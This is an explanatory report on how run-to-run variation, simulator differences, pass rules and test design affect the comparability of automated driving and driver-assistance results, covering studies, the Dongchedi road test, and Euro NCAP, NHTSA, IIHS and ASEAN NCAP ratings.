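### Sources of variation

Small deviations matter most when a result is close to the limit. In the 25-metre cut-in under Regulation No. 157, the driver in performance model 1 closes on the other car at 40 km/h and avoids it by 0.9 metres. For a car that reacts and brakes exactly like that model, each of these deviations would use up at least half of the margin:

| Source of variation | Example | Change in the smallest gap |
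|---|---|---|
| Starting speed | The vehicle under test is 1 km/h too fast | −0.8 m |
| Starting position | The other car is 0.5 m too close when it leaves its normal zone | −0.5 m |
| Target placement | The dummy starts 10 cm too far from the lane marking and drifts over at 1 m/s | −1.1 m |
| Surface | The road has 10% less grip | −0.9 m |
| Light or sensor noise | The car detects the cut-in 0.05 s later | −0.6 m |

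ISO 22733-1 (2022), a test method for automatic emergency braking, controls the track, weather, surroundings, tyres, brakes and loading, and has criteria for deciding whether a run was valid.

A manufacturer may send the car a new software version between two days of testing, and this can change the result by any amount. The system can also behave differently without any update. Its processors run many tasks at once, and if a neural network finishes slightly late, the car may have to act on the next camera image. At 20 images a second, that delays its response by another 0.05 seconds.

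### What one run can tell

If a laboratory runs a test once on each of two identical cars that pass it 80% of the time, there is a 32% chance that one car passes and the other fails.

A single pass is weak evidence too. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles, $n$ passes in a row show, with 95% confidence, a pass rate of at least

$$R = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

At 95% confidence, one pass shows that a car's true pass rate is at least 5%, and three passes in a row show at least 37%. It takes 29 passes in a row to show 90%, and 299 to show 99%. China's draft rule sets one run per track test for navigation-assisted systems, so a pass rules out only cars that fail almost every time. Media comparisons that rely on single runs have the same weakness, and this criticism is relevant to the test by the Chinese car site Dongchedi.

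If the rule required 29 straight passes, even a good car that passes 99% of runs would fail about one attempt at the series in four. The formula also assumes independent runs, and 29 runs on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence of how the car performs at dusk.

Ranking cars takes even more runs. If one car passes 90% of the time and another 80%, a laboratory would need about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring distances takes far fewer runs than counting passes. If the smallest gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, about seven runs per car are enough to detect an average difference of half a metre.

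### Repeated braking tests on a track

Much of the evidence from tracks concerns automatic emergency braking rather than automated driving. Forkenbrock and Snyder (2015), in *NHTSA's 2014 Automatic Emergency Braking Test Track Evaluations*, tested four cars and repeated the tests on one of them, a Jeep Grand Cherokee, once a month for four months. In two of the tests, the speed reduction from braking varied between months by more than chance would explain, but the differences were below 1 mph and did not affect whether the car met the reference values in at least seven of eight runs. Variation in temperature between 9 and 27 °C made no meaningful difference.

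False alarms were less consistent. When the cars drove over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in roads, an Acura braked in one of eight runs at 25 mph. A second function, which strengthens the driver's braking, reacted to the plate in six of eight runs at that speed and in all eight at 45 mph. The Jeep had one false alarm in eight runs at 45 mph. If a car has a one-in-eight chance of a false alarm on each run, a single run will miss the fault seven times out of eight, and three runs will miss it about two times out of three.

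These monthly tests measured repeatability. To measure reproducibility, several laboratories would have to test the same car in turn, each with its own track, staff and equipment. There is partial evidence on the effect of equipment. In *Automatic Emergency Braking*, Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues analysed tests of 54 vehicles. They combined results from three designs of dummy car because earlier comparisons had found that the design hardly affected how cars responded. They also used centimetre-level positioning and, in most cases, driving robots to keep speeds and positions within tolerance.

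The rule for combining runs can matter as much as the equipment. Anctil and colleagues generally counted a car as able to avoid a collision at a given speed if it did so in five of seven runs, but for some scenarios they required two of three. NHTSA's researchers used seven of eight, and China's track standard for automated cars requires three of three. The chance of passing differs greatly between these rules:

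| Rule | Car that succeeds in 50% of runs | 80% of runs | 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 50% | 90% | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 13% | 51% | 73% |
| 5 of 7 | 23% | 85% | 97% |
| 7 of 8 | 4% | 50% | 81% |

A car that succeeds in 80% of runs would usually pass at a laboratory that requires two successes in three runs, but only about half the time at one that requires seven in eight. A car that succeeds in only 50% of runs would still pass the two-in-three test half the time.

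### An automated car on the track and in simulation

Fully automated cars can vary much more from run to run. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a car running Apollo as it turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario, of which 2% were unsafe, and chose seven to run on a track with a pedestrian dummy. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

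| Case | Result in simulation | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unsafe | 2.2 m | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | Unsafe | 1.9 m | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | Marginally safe | 4.1 m | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | Marginally safe | 4.8 m | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | Marginally safe | 5.9 m | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
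| S1 | Safe | 5.5 m | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | Safe | 6.0 m | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

The simulation was useful for choosing tests. Of the eight track runs it predicted to be unsafe, five were, compared with one of the other fifteen. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a split this clear less than 1% of the time. But the simulated distance was a poor guide to any particular run. A laboratory that ran F1 only once would have had an even chance of passing the car.

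Even the two failures in F1 had different causes. In one, which ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the other, it alternated between giving way and trying to pass. A developer who investigated only one of these runs would have missed the other fault.

Some of the variation came from the test equipment. The dummy could not start automatically when the car reached a set distance, so someone had to start it by hand at the end of a countdown. To separate this from other causes, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four runs five more times, using the timings measured on the track. Averaged over the whole path, the simulated and real cars differed by 0.9 to 1.4 on a scale that combines metres and seconds, while the five simulations differed from each other by 0.2 to 0.4. The simulator always produced the same output from the same input, so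 the differences between the five simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

The study used a 2019 version of Apollo and only 23 track runs. Setting up took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 29 runs of a single case would take five to seven hours.

### One system in two simulators

Simulation makes tests easier to repeat, but manufacturers use different simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested one pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The system warns the driver but does not brake. In each simulator, a search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, speed and direction to find collisions and near misses. It produced 400 such scenarios in each simulator, and the system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229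 of them in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

The simulators' totals were almost the same, but their verdicts on individual scenarios often differed. When Borg and colleagues ran each set in the other simulator, only 78 of the 229 PreScan failures (34%) also failed in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 Pro-SiVIC failures (90%) also failed in PreScan. Overall, the verdict changed in 47% of the PreScan scenarios and 6% of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

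The researchers had kept the two simulations as similar as they could, with a straight road, no buildings and the same detection software. But the simulated pedestrians had different clothes and ran differently, and each simulator had its own models of sensors and movement. When the PreScan scenarios were rerun in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other in 125 of them. The pedestrian's smallest distance from the system's warning area changed by no more than about a metre between simulators in almost nine out of ten scenarios, but minimum time to collision often changed by more than 3.5 seconds.

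One conclusion, that the system failed at speeds above 72 km/h, held in both simulators. A regulator could rely on that finding more than on a list of individual failures from either program. The study included no track test, so it cannot show which simulator was closer to reality. The programs were 2018 and 2019 versions, so the size of the disagreement may be different today.

### Repeating a simulation

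The same simulator can also give different results when a test is repeated. Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the test or the software. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reported that 1% to 5% of its simulated tests were flaky and discarded them.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that the problem could be much larger. They ran each test ten times in five combinations of simulator and driving software. For each combination, they reported the share of tests that passed on some runs and failed on others, using the requirement whose results varied most. The share was 1% in a simple lane-keeping task and 74% for the BeamNG simulator's built-in driver. In CARLA, a widely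 used open-source simulator, it was 6%, 16% or 40%, depending on the driving software. Flakiness therefore depends on both the simulator and the software, so a manufacturer cannot assume that a simulator will be as repeatable with its own system as with someone else's.

Running a test only once can also miss failures. Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 tests once each on one of the driving systems in CARLA and found 19 violations of the safe distance from other vehicles. They found 66 when they ran another 1,000 tests ten times each and kept the worst result for each test. A manufacturer that runs its tests once will therefore tend to report fewer failures than an equally good rival that repeats them.

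Discarding flaky tests, whose results vary between runs, would remove some of the most important evidence, because a car that sometimes crashes in a given situation is a safety problem even if it usually passes. Amini and colleagues watched repeated runs of 40 such tests and saw something physically impossible in only one, where the streets disappeared. The others showed unstable control or small differences in ordinary driving. For example, one car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

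*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) confirmed the problem in CARLA but did not find it in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. The study ran 128 scenarios from a public CARLA benchmark ten times each. In 40 of them (31%), the number of collisions or other violations varied between runs, though this did not always change a pass to a fail. None of the 200 MetaDrive scenarios varied, but they used different driving software and had no pedestrians or cyclists.

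In one CARLA scenario, the car met another at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it got through safely, hit the other car, became stuck, or became stuck and then caused several collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions grew into different outcomes. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time because of a software bug, and the simulator counted anywhere from zero to five collisions.

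The study used an old version of CARLA, and CARLA's developers say newer versions are more deterministic. But ten repeats can miss rare variation. A scenario that turns out differently in one run out of twenty would give the same result in all ten repeats about 60% of the time.

The logs may not contain the reason two runs differ. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed in the scene. The scenarios in that study took about 13 minutes each, so running one ten times would take more than two hours. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (July 2026) still described unpredictable variation as a significant problem in common simulators, though it relied on Amini's and Osikowicz's studies for that claim.

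Making the simulator deterministic solves only part of the problem. At the four-way stop, a deterministic simulator would produce the same one of the four outcomes every time. If that were the safe outcome, the car would pass a thousand repeats, and the tester would never see the collisions. Testers would learn more by varying the starting positions by a few centimetres, recording the random seed of each run so that others can repeat it, and reporting how often the car fails.

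Some researchers combine simulators instead. One method, *digital siblings*, prioritizes failures on which two simulators agree. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), the two simulators together predicted a lane-keeping system's failures on a digital twin (a virtual copy of a particular vehicle) better than either did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) develops the idea by searching for failures that several simulators share. Agreement makes a failure more credible, but a failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real, since the others may not model glare or spray well enough to reproduce it.

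### Replaying a recording or letting the software drive

Public research benchmarks can avoid most of this variation by using replay tests, also called open-loop tests. The software receives recorded sensor data and plans a path at each moment, and a program compares the plan with what the human driver did. The plan never affects what happens next, so every system faces the same data. In an interactive, or closed-loop, test, the software controls a simulated car and must respond to the results of its own decisions.

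A replay can hide errors that build up. Suppose the software's plan always puts the car 5 centimetres too far left after one second. In a replay, the recording puts the car back in the human's position each time, so the error stays at 5 centimetres. If the software is driving and doesn't correct itself, the car is a metre off course after 20 seconds. A replay can also penalise good driving, for example when the software safely passes a parked van that the human waited behind.

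*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Daniel Dauner and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the type of test can reverse the ranking of two systems on nuPlan, a public benchmark built from recorded city driving. When each system drove in simulated traffic that reacted to it, the paper's rule-based planner scored 92 out of 100 and a neural network scored 54. In the replay test, the rule-based planner scored 42 and the neural network 86.

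The researchers then combined the rule-based planner with the neural network, which adjusted only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead. The planner's replay score doubled to 84, but its driving score stayed at 92 because the car replans long before it reaches the adjusted part.

Newer benchmarks are designed to combine the consistency of replay with the relevance of interactive driving. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 paper, adds artificial views from positions near the recorded path to test whether the software can recover from a small error. The method's scores explained about 80% of the variation in interactive scores, compared with 70% for the best earlier replay method. That is good enough to screen out weak systems, but two similar systems could still rank in a different order in interactive tests. Interactive benchmarks still test driving more directly,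 but the CARLA results show that ranking systems on them requires repeated runs.

### A standard for virtual test environments

Regulators who accept simulation results need a way to judge the simulator. In October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments used to evaluate automated driving systems (ISO, 2026). It covers both open-loop and closed-loop testing. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

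The scheme assesses a virtual test environment on its performance, its development process and its use, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Performance includes whether the simulated car brakes like the real one during a cut-in. A sound development process makes it less likely that an update to the tyre model will make the braking less realistic without anyone noticing. Use matters because a simulator that engineers have checked only on dry roads may be unsuitable for a cut-in in the rain, however accurate it is otherwise.

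A common scheme should make evidence about simulators easier to compare, because two manufacturers could answer the same questions and an approval authority would not have to invent a method for each. Highways News reports that the scheme's results can support an application under UN Regulation No. 185 but do not replace the regulation's requirements.

The scheme does not make driving results comparable. ISO excludes the automated driving system's performance from the scheme's scope, so manufacturers can still choose different cut-ins, pass criteria and numbers of runs. ISO also excludes the validation of individual models, such as those of a radar or a tyre, so someone has to check these separately. Such models are among the parts that may have caused PreScan and Pro-SiVIC to disagree.

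Two manufacturers' simulators could both qualify for testing motorway cut-ins and still produce different pass-or-fail results on a close one, because a simulator can match the real car well on average but be wrong by half a metre in a case where that changes the result. A regulator could measure how often this happens by having both manufacturers run the same reference driving system through a few hundred identical cut-ins and counting the results that differ. If 10% of them differed, a gap of three percentage points between the manufacturers' own pass rates would not justify ranking one car above the other.

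## How manufacturers' systems compare on shared test suites

The well-known public comparisons between manufacturers all test driver assistance. There appears to be no suite on which several makers of automated driving systems have published results. Beijing has come closest, with a draft track test for automated cars. Subsidiaries of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, three companies that run driverless taxis, helped to write it. One aim of the test, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车》北京市地方标准编制说明*, is to make results comparable. The draft, Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, contains common test items and overall pass conditions. Outsiders could rank the companies only if someone published their scores, and nobody seems to have done so. Research benchmarks such as nuPlan rank planning software, not manufacturers'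 cars, and the main public evidence on Waymo is its crash rates.

### The Dongchedi test

One of the largest comparisons took place in China in July 2025. Dongchedi, a car site backed by ByteDance, tested cars with driver assistance in 15 accident scenarios, six on a closed motorway and nine on closed city roads. It used real roads because some systems do not switch on anywhere else. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that each car had one attempt at each scenario and either passed or failed. The motorway test involved 36 models at about 120 km/h, and 26 of them also took the city test.

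The table combines Luo's figures with the accounts in two Electrek articles, *Chinese real-world self-driving test* and *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*.

| Road | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | The car ahead swerves away and reveals a stopped car | A Xiaomi SU7 braked, eased off, braked again and crashed |
| Motorway | Roadworks close the lane at short notice | The Tesla Model X drove into them |
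| Motorway, night | A lorry sticks out into the lane beside roadworks | 47% of cars passed |
| Motorway, night | An unlit crashed car blocks two lanes | Many cars failed |
| Motorway | A car joins and cuts straight across to the left lane | Only the best car of each brand took part |
| Motorway | A wild boar runs across | Only the Model X avoided it |
| City | A stopped vehicle hides an oncoming car at a roundabout | A Xiaomi SU7 Ultra stopped at the entry, confused |
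| City | The car must move left through a line of traffic on the roundabout | Six cars missed the turn and kept circling |
| City | Four children run into the road | 58% of cars stopped in time |
| City | A broken-down car stands behind a warning triangle | No car hit it |
| City | The car must make a U-turn | The Tesla Model 3 failed |
| City | A car turns left in front at a junction without signals | Many cars did not give way |
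| City | A car reverses into the road | Both Teslas clipped it |
| City | A scooter changes lanes | 62% of cars failed |
| City | The car turns left past a scooter and a pedestrian | A Denza Z9 ran over a child dummy and drove on |

ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* gives 44 passes in 183 motorway runs (24%) and 103 passes in 233 city runs (44%). Other reports mention 216 and 234 runs, which are the totals if all 36 cars had run the 6 motorway scenarios and all 26 cars had run the 9 city scenarios. There were fewer motorway runs because damage put some cars out (a Mercedes C-Class broke its radar when it hit the boar) and because Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder scenarios. The reports don't explain the one missing city run. Luo gives an overall pass rate of 35.74%, while the counts give 35.3%. That difference would arise if Dongchedi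 averaged the pass rates of the 15 scenarios instead of pooling the runs.

Reported figures for individual models are less consistent. Electrek gives the Aito M8 one pass in six motorway runs, while Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self-driving tech tests* gives it one in five. Visor's list also accounts for only 40 of the 44 passes. The reports agree on the top two places.

To pass a scenario, a car had to do more than avoid a crash. No car hit the broken-down vehicle, yet Electrek lists that scenario among the Model 3's four city failures, and the U-turn scenario had no obstacle to hit. The city score therefore combines safety with navigation. The one-attempt rule had at least one exception. The Model 3 drove into a cycle lane at the roundabout entry and got through on a second try, and Electrek does not count that scenario as a failure.

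### How much of the ranking is luck

On the motorway, the Tesla Model 3 and Model X each passed five of six scenarios. Visor lists four models with three passes: the XPeng G6, the Aito M9, the Luxeed R7 and the Denza Z9GT. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.55 that two equally good cars would differ at least as much as five passes against three. For five passes against one, the probability is 0.08. Only a car with no passes differs from the Teslas at the usual 5% threshold, with a probability of 0.015.

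The two Teslas also failed different scenarios. The Model X drove into the roadworks, while the Model 3 detected the boar but did not slow down enough. In the city, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios and the Model 3 passed five. If the cars were equally capable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. Electrek treats the two as having the same system but notes that they may have had different software versions.

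Huawei's driver assistance makes a larger comparison possible, because several brands use it. Six models from Aito, Luxeed and Avatr scored as follows on the motorway, according to Visor:

| Model | Passes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Aito M9 | 3 | 6 |
| Luxeed R7 | 3 | 6 |
| Avatr 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Aito M7 | 2 | 5 |
| Avatr 07 | 2 | 5 |
| Aito M8 | 1 | 5 |

Together the models passed 13 of 33 runs, or 39%. If every model had a 39% chance of passing each run, luck alone would typically spread the scores at least this widely. The results therefore give no reason to think that the M9 is better than the M8, even though it passed three times as many runs.

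They don't show that the six systems are identical either. Internet Info Agency (2026) describes four versions of Huawei's system, from a base version for cheaper cars to a flagship, with different sensors. Huawei had also launched a new generation, ADS 4, in April 2025, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2025). Reports of the Dongchedi test do not identify the software each car was running, so nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the difference came from sensors, software or luck.

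The cars' rankings also depended on the choice of scenarios. The Wey Lanshan was among the best cars on the motorway and among the worst in the city. Toyota's bZ3X did the opposite, passing two of six scenarios on the motorway and seven of nine in the city.

### Criticism and replies

Critics of the test said that speed and following distance varied between models, and some suspected that people had intervened in the runs or blocked sensors. Others thought the scenarios were too extreme. A small difference in following distance could decide the result of the first motorway scenario. Suppose a car is following another at 120 km/h, and the one ahead swerves away when it is 50 metres from a stopped vehicle. If the following car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 86 metres to stop. With a time gap of one second, it has 83 metres and hits the stopped vehicle at about 24 km/h.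 With a gap of two seconds, it has 117 metres and stops about 30 metres short of the vehicle.

If the driver can choose the following distance, the outcome may depend on the setting the tester picked. If the system allows only short distances, a crash is a fair result, since every owner would face the same risk. Electrek notes that Dongchedi's test driver often remarked on how closely the cars were following.

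Li Nan, a former executive at the phone maker Meizu, defended the lack of control, arguing that nobody can control every variable on a real road and that such "unfair" tests may be closer to what drivers experience, according to ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test*. That is a good argument for testing on real roads, but ranking systems this way requires more runs.

Dongchedi said it wanted to show the limits of driver assistance, not to rank brands. Manufacturers still read the results as a ranking. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company had achieved the top results in China without local training data. Grace Tao, a Tesla vice president, was more restrained and said rankings were not the point. Huawei's car alliance, HIMA, declined to comment. GAC Toyota pointed to the bZ3X's city score, and an executive at Voyah, which had no car in the test, called for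 mandatory safety standards.

On the day the first video appeared, the state broadcaster CCTV described the test as a joint project with Dongchedi, then removed the reference to a partnership from its post. A senior official at the Ministry of Public Security said the same day that every "intelligent driving" system then on sale in China was driver assistance and that the driver remained responsible.

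No independent organisation appears to have repeated the test. In September 2025, during a dispute over tests in which a "vanishing" car ahead reveals a hazard, HIMA released a video of its own system handling that situation. A manufacturer's demonstration like this does not show how often the system fails.

### Euro NCAP's assisted driving grades

Euro NCAP grades driver assistance systems on a weighted total of two scores, described in *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025). "Assistance Competence" covers honest marketing, clear alerts, driver monitoring, steering that works with the driver, speed limit detection and adaptive cruise control. "Safety Backup" covers whether the car avoids collisions with other road users, what it does when a sensor is blocked, and whether it stops safely if the driver becomes unresponsive.

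| Car | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | 85% | 92% | Very good |
| Toyota bZ4X | 83% | 89% | Very good |
| Renault 5 | 73% | 92% | Very good |
| Kia EV3 | 74% | 88% | Very good |
| XPeng G9 | 71% | 71% | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62% | 79% | Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62% | 72% | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65% | 62% | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30% | 94% | Moderate |

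The grades don't show how much the cars' scores differ. The Tesla had the best Safety Backup score of the nine cars and the MG the worst, but both were graded "Moderate". If the Tesla had scored the median 71% for Assistance Competence, its combined score would have equalled that of the Renault 5, which was graded "Very good". The Mazda and the Volvo received different grades although their Assistance Competence scores were equal and their Safety Backup scores differed by only seven points.

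Euro NCAP marked the Tesla down partly because the name "Autopilot" and the company's promotional material suggest full automation. A driver who expects too much of a system may stop watching the road. But software changes could not improve that part of the score, and a track test would not detect the problem.

### The American ratings

The US New Car Assessment Program, run by NHTSA, uses pass/fail tests. Four older tests cover collision warnings, braking and lane departure warnings. The program recently added four more, for pedestrian emergency braking, lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention. In May 2026 a version of the Tesla Model Y, which had already passed the older tests, became the first model to pass the new ones, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*.

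These tests mostly cover brief warnings and interventions, which count as Level 0, so the result provides little information about Tesla's Level 2 system. Being first is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because NHTSA did not name any car that failed in its announcement. Rivals may have done worse, or they may not have taken the tests yet.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates partial automation, its term for systems such as Autopilot, on whether the system keeps the driver attentive and prevents misuse. The rating does not cover how well the car drives. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports on 14 systems, each tested over multiple trials. IIHS rated one "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor".

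Under the criteria, a system should give two types of alert within 10 seconds if the driver looks away or has no hands ready to steer. It should add a third, or begin slowing down, within 20 seconds, and start an emergency slowdown within 35 if the driver still does not respond. Four systems met all the requirements for alerts, but only General Motors' Super Cruise met all those for emergencies. None met every requirement for driver monitoring, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera.

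Systems from the same manufacturer can receive different ratings. IIHS rated one of the two systems offered on the Lexus LS "acceptable" and the other "poor". The results are also getting old. The two Tesla systems ran software that predated a December 2023 recall, and IIHS (2026) lists no new round of safeguard ratings among its announcements from May to October 2026.

### Three drives on a public road in Malaysia

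The newest suite, the Intelligent Vehicle Advanced Safety Assessment (IVASA) for Southeast Asia, is meant to fix some of the problems with the Dongchedi test. The Malaysian Institute of Road Safety Research and CAERI, a Chinese automotive testing company, released it on 28 July 2026. CAERI developed the suite's core technology and equipment and also offers testing services to Chinese carmakers, according to Liangjiang New Area's *Liangjiang enterprise aids ASEAN's first intelligent vehicle safety protocol* (2026). Independent supervision would be valuable because a company that designs a test and advises the manufacturers taking it has a conflict of interest.

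ASEAN NCAP's *Test Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* (2026) specifies two public routes, a motorway route of about 79.5 km and an urban one of about 32.9 km. Testers drive each route three times, with fixed departure windows for peak and off-peak traffic. They set the following distance to the middle level and the driving mode to standard, which addresses one of the main complaints about Dongchedi.

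The traffic remains uncontrolled. On motorway slip roads, the protocol counts another vehicle as interfering if, for example, it is between 2 and 100 metres ahead in the same lane. One car might have a lorry 2 metres ahead and another a lorry 100 metres ahead, yet both would receive a score for the same test condition.

Under ASEAN NCAP's *Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance*, a car earns 100% for completing a task unaided, usually 60% if it asks the driver to take over or warns that its assistance is degrading, and nothing if it fails without a warning. Testers score every encounter separately, drop the lowest 10% of results for each condition (always at least one), and average the rest.

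That minimum matters for conditions that occur only once per route, such as choosing the correct branch of a slip road. Three drives give three results, and the worst is discarded, so a car that takes the wrong branch once could still receive full marks for that condition, apart from a possible half-point penalty.

The middle tier also affects what the score means. Suppose a car meets a condition 20 times, completes the task 10 times and fails without warning 10 times. With the two lowest results dropped, it scores about 56%. A car that hands over to the driver all 20 times scores 60%. Ranking the second car higher makes sense for a system that relies on an attentive driver, but it means the score does not measure how well the car drives.

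Cars take either the motorway test or the urban test, depending on their equipment, and the result becomes the overall driving score. Two cars with 82% might have completed entirely different tasks, so comparing them requires knowing which test each one took.

### Tesla across the suites

Tesla appears in enough suites to show how far a manufacturer's standing depends on the test:

| Suite | Tesla model | Main subject | Result |
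|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS safeguards, March 2024 | Model 3, two systems | Attention and misuse | Poor for both |
| Euro NCAP, June 2025 | Model S | Driver engagement and collision avoidance | 30% and 94%, Moderate |
| Dongchedi, July 2025 | Model 3 and Model X | Staged accident scenarios | 5 of 6 each on the motorway; 5 and 8 of 9 in the city |
| US New Car Assessment Program, May 2026 | Model Y | Warnings and emergency interventions | Passed all eight tests |

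The Model Y also earned an IIHS Top Safety Pick+ award in September 2026, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). That award depends on crash tests, headlights and front crash prevention, and is separate from the safeguards rating.

The contrast could come from differences in the cars and software tested, in what the suites measured, or in their pass rules. The Euro NCAP result helps to separate these explanations. Euro NCAP assessed one car with one system and gave it 94% for avoiding collisions and providing a fallback but 30% for competence as an assistant. Because the car and software were the same, the difference between the two scores must come from what Euro NCAP was measuring. This matches the pattern across the other suites, where Tesla did well at avoiding collisions and badly at keeping the driver involved.

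Differences in cars and software still account for some of the variation. The two Teslas in the Dongchedi test did not fail the same scenarios, and the American result applies only to Model Ys built from 12 November 2025. Euro NCAP tested Tesla's Autopilot, while TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) reports that the cars in China used the local version of Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable driver assistance system.

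Pass rules affect how large the contrast looks. IIHS can rate a system "poor" for lacking several safeguards, even if the rest work reliably. NHTSA's tests give no extra credit to a car that passes easily. According to the Israeli news site Walla (2026), the British magazine Auto Express compared driver assistance in seven popular models in November 2026, placed models from Jaecoo and Leapmotor last, and also criticised Tesla.

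### Whether the suites agree

No published study appears to have correlated manufacturers' rankings on different suites. One reason is that too few cars have been tested on more than one suite with the same software. Even with nine shared cars, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The two halves of the Euro NCAP assessment offer a rough substitute. Across the nine cars in the table, the rank correlation between Assistance Competence and Safety Backup is only about 0.2, but it rises to about 0.7 without the Tesla. For most of these manufacturers, good collision avoidance and good driver support tend to go together, but in a sample this small, one car with widely differing scores is enough to hide the pattern.

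Results from different crash-avoidance tests don't always agree either. Electrek noted that some cars had passed Dongchedi's earlier tests of automatic emergency braking but did worse when driver assistance was active. In the first motorway scenario, the Xiaomi SU7 indicated that emergency braking had begun, then briefly stopped slowing down. A good score for emergency braking alone may therefore not carry over to situations where driver assistance is also steering and controlling speed.

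Results agree more for city driving. *2025年主流车企城市NOA试驾报告* (Huang, 2025), a stockbroker's report on road tests, put XPeng, Huawei, Li Auto and Tesla in the top tier, with Wey, Zeekr and Xiaomi close behind. Four months later, Tesla and cars with Huawei's system were near the top of Dongchedi's city test, Wey and Zeekr were near the bottom, and Xiaomi was middling at best. The two tests were very different, since Huang judged ordinary journeys partly on comfort and on how often the driver had to take over. But Huang warned that the judgements were subjective and declined to rank individual companies. The report was also written to inform investors, not to establish which car is safest.

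Ordinary journeys can reveal faults that crash scenarios miss. Huang found that Tesla's system handled complex situations smoothly but often broke Chinese traffic rules. A driver who is regularly fined might reasonably prefer a system that follows the rules better, even if it passes one fewer staged emergency test.

IIHS and Euro NCAP agree most clearly on how Tesla's assistance responds when the driver steers. IIHS found in 2024 that only Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems switched off lane centring whenever the driver steered. In 2025 Euro NCAP criticised the Tesla Model S because its assistance disengaged when the driver overrode the steering. Since the two organisations observed the same behaviour in different models, it is very unlikely to be an accident of testing.

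### Tuning to known tests

Test results can lead manufacturers to change their cars. In October 2024 Euro NCAP graded the BYD ATTO 3's assistance system "Not Recommended", partly because it failed to respond appropriately to cars and motorcycles ahead. BYD revised the system and also improved earlier cars. Euro NCAP's *BYD improves Assisted Driving system* (2025) reports that the latest cars earned a "Good" grade less than a year after the first result.

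The same trend appears across the industry. In an IIHS test of frontal crash prevention with cars, motorcycles and lorries, more than 70% of the 85 2025-model vehicles earned one of the two best ratings, and the share among 2026 models has passed 77%, according to IIHS. IIHS did not yet require the test for an award when the 2025 vehicles took it, so the wish to win that year's award cannot explain their results, though manufacturers may have been preparing for later years.

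Manufacturers may have improved their cars in general, or only at the speeds and distances used in the tests. The BYD and IIHS figures cannot show which happened, because both come from the published test.

IVASA's track tests are easy for manufacturers to design for. ASEAN NCAP's *Evaluation Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance* (2026) publishes the exact speeds in advance, and most tests award points only if the car avoids a collision. In the night-time cut-in, for example, the car under test travels at 80 km/h and the other car at 50 km/h. Another test has a wild boar crossing at 10 km/h.

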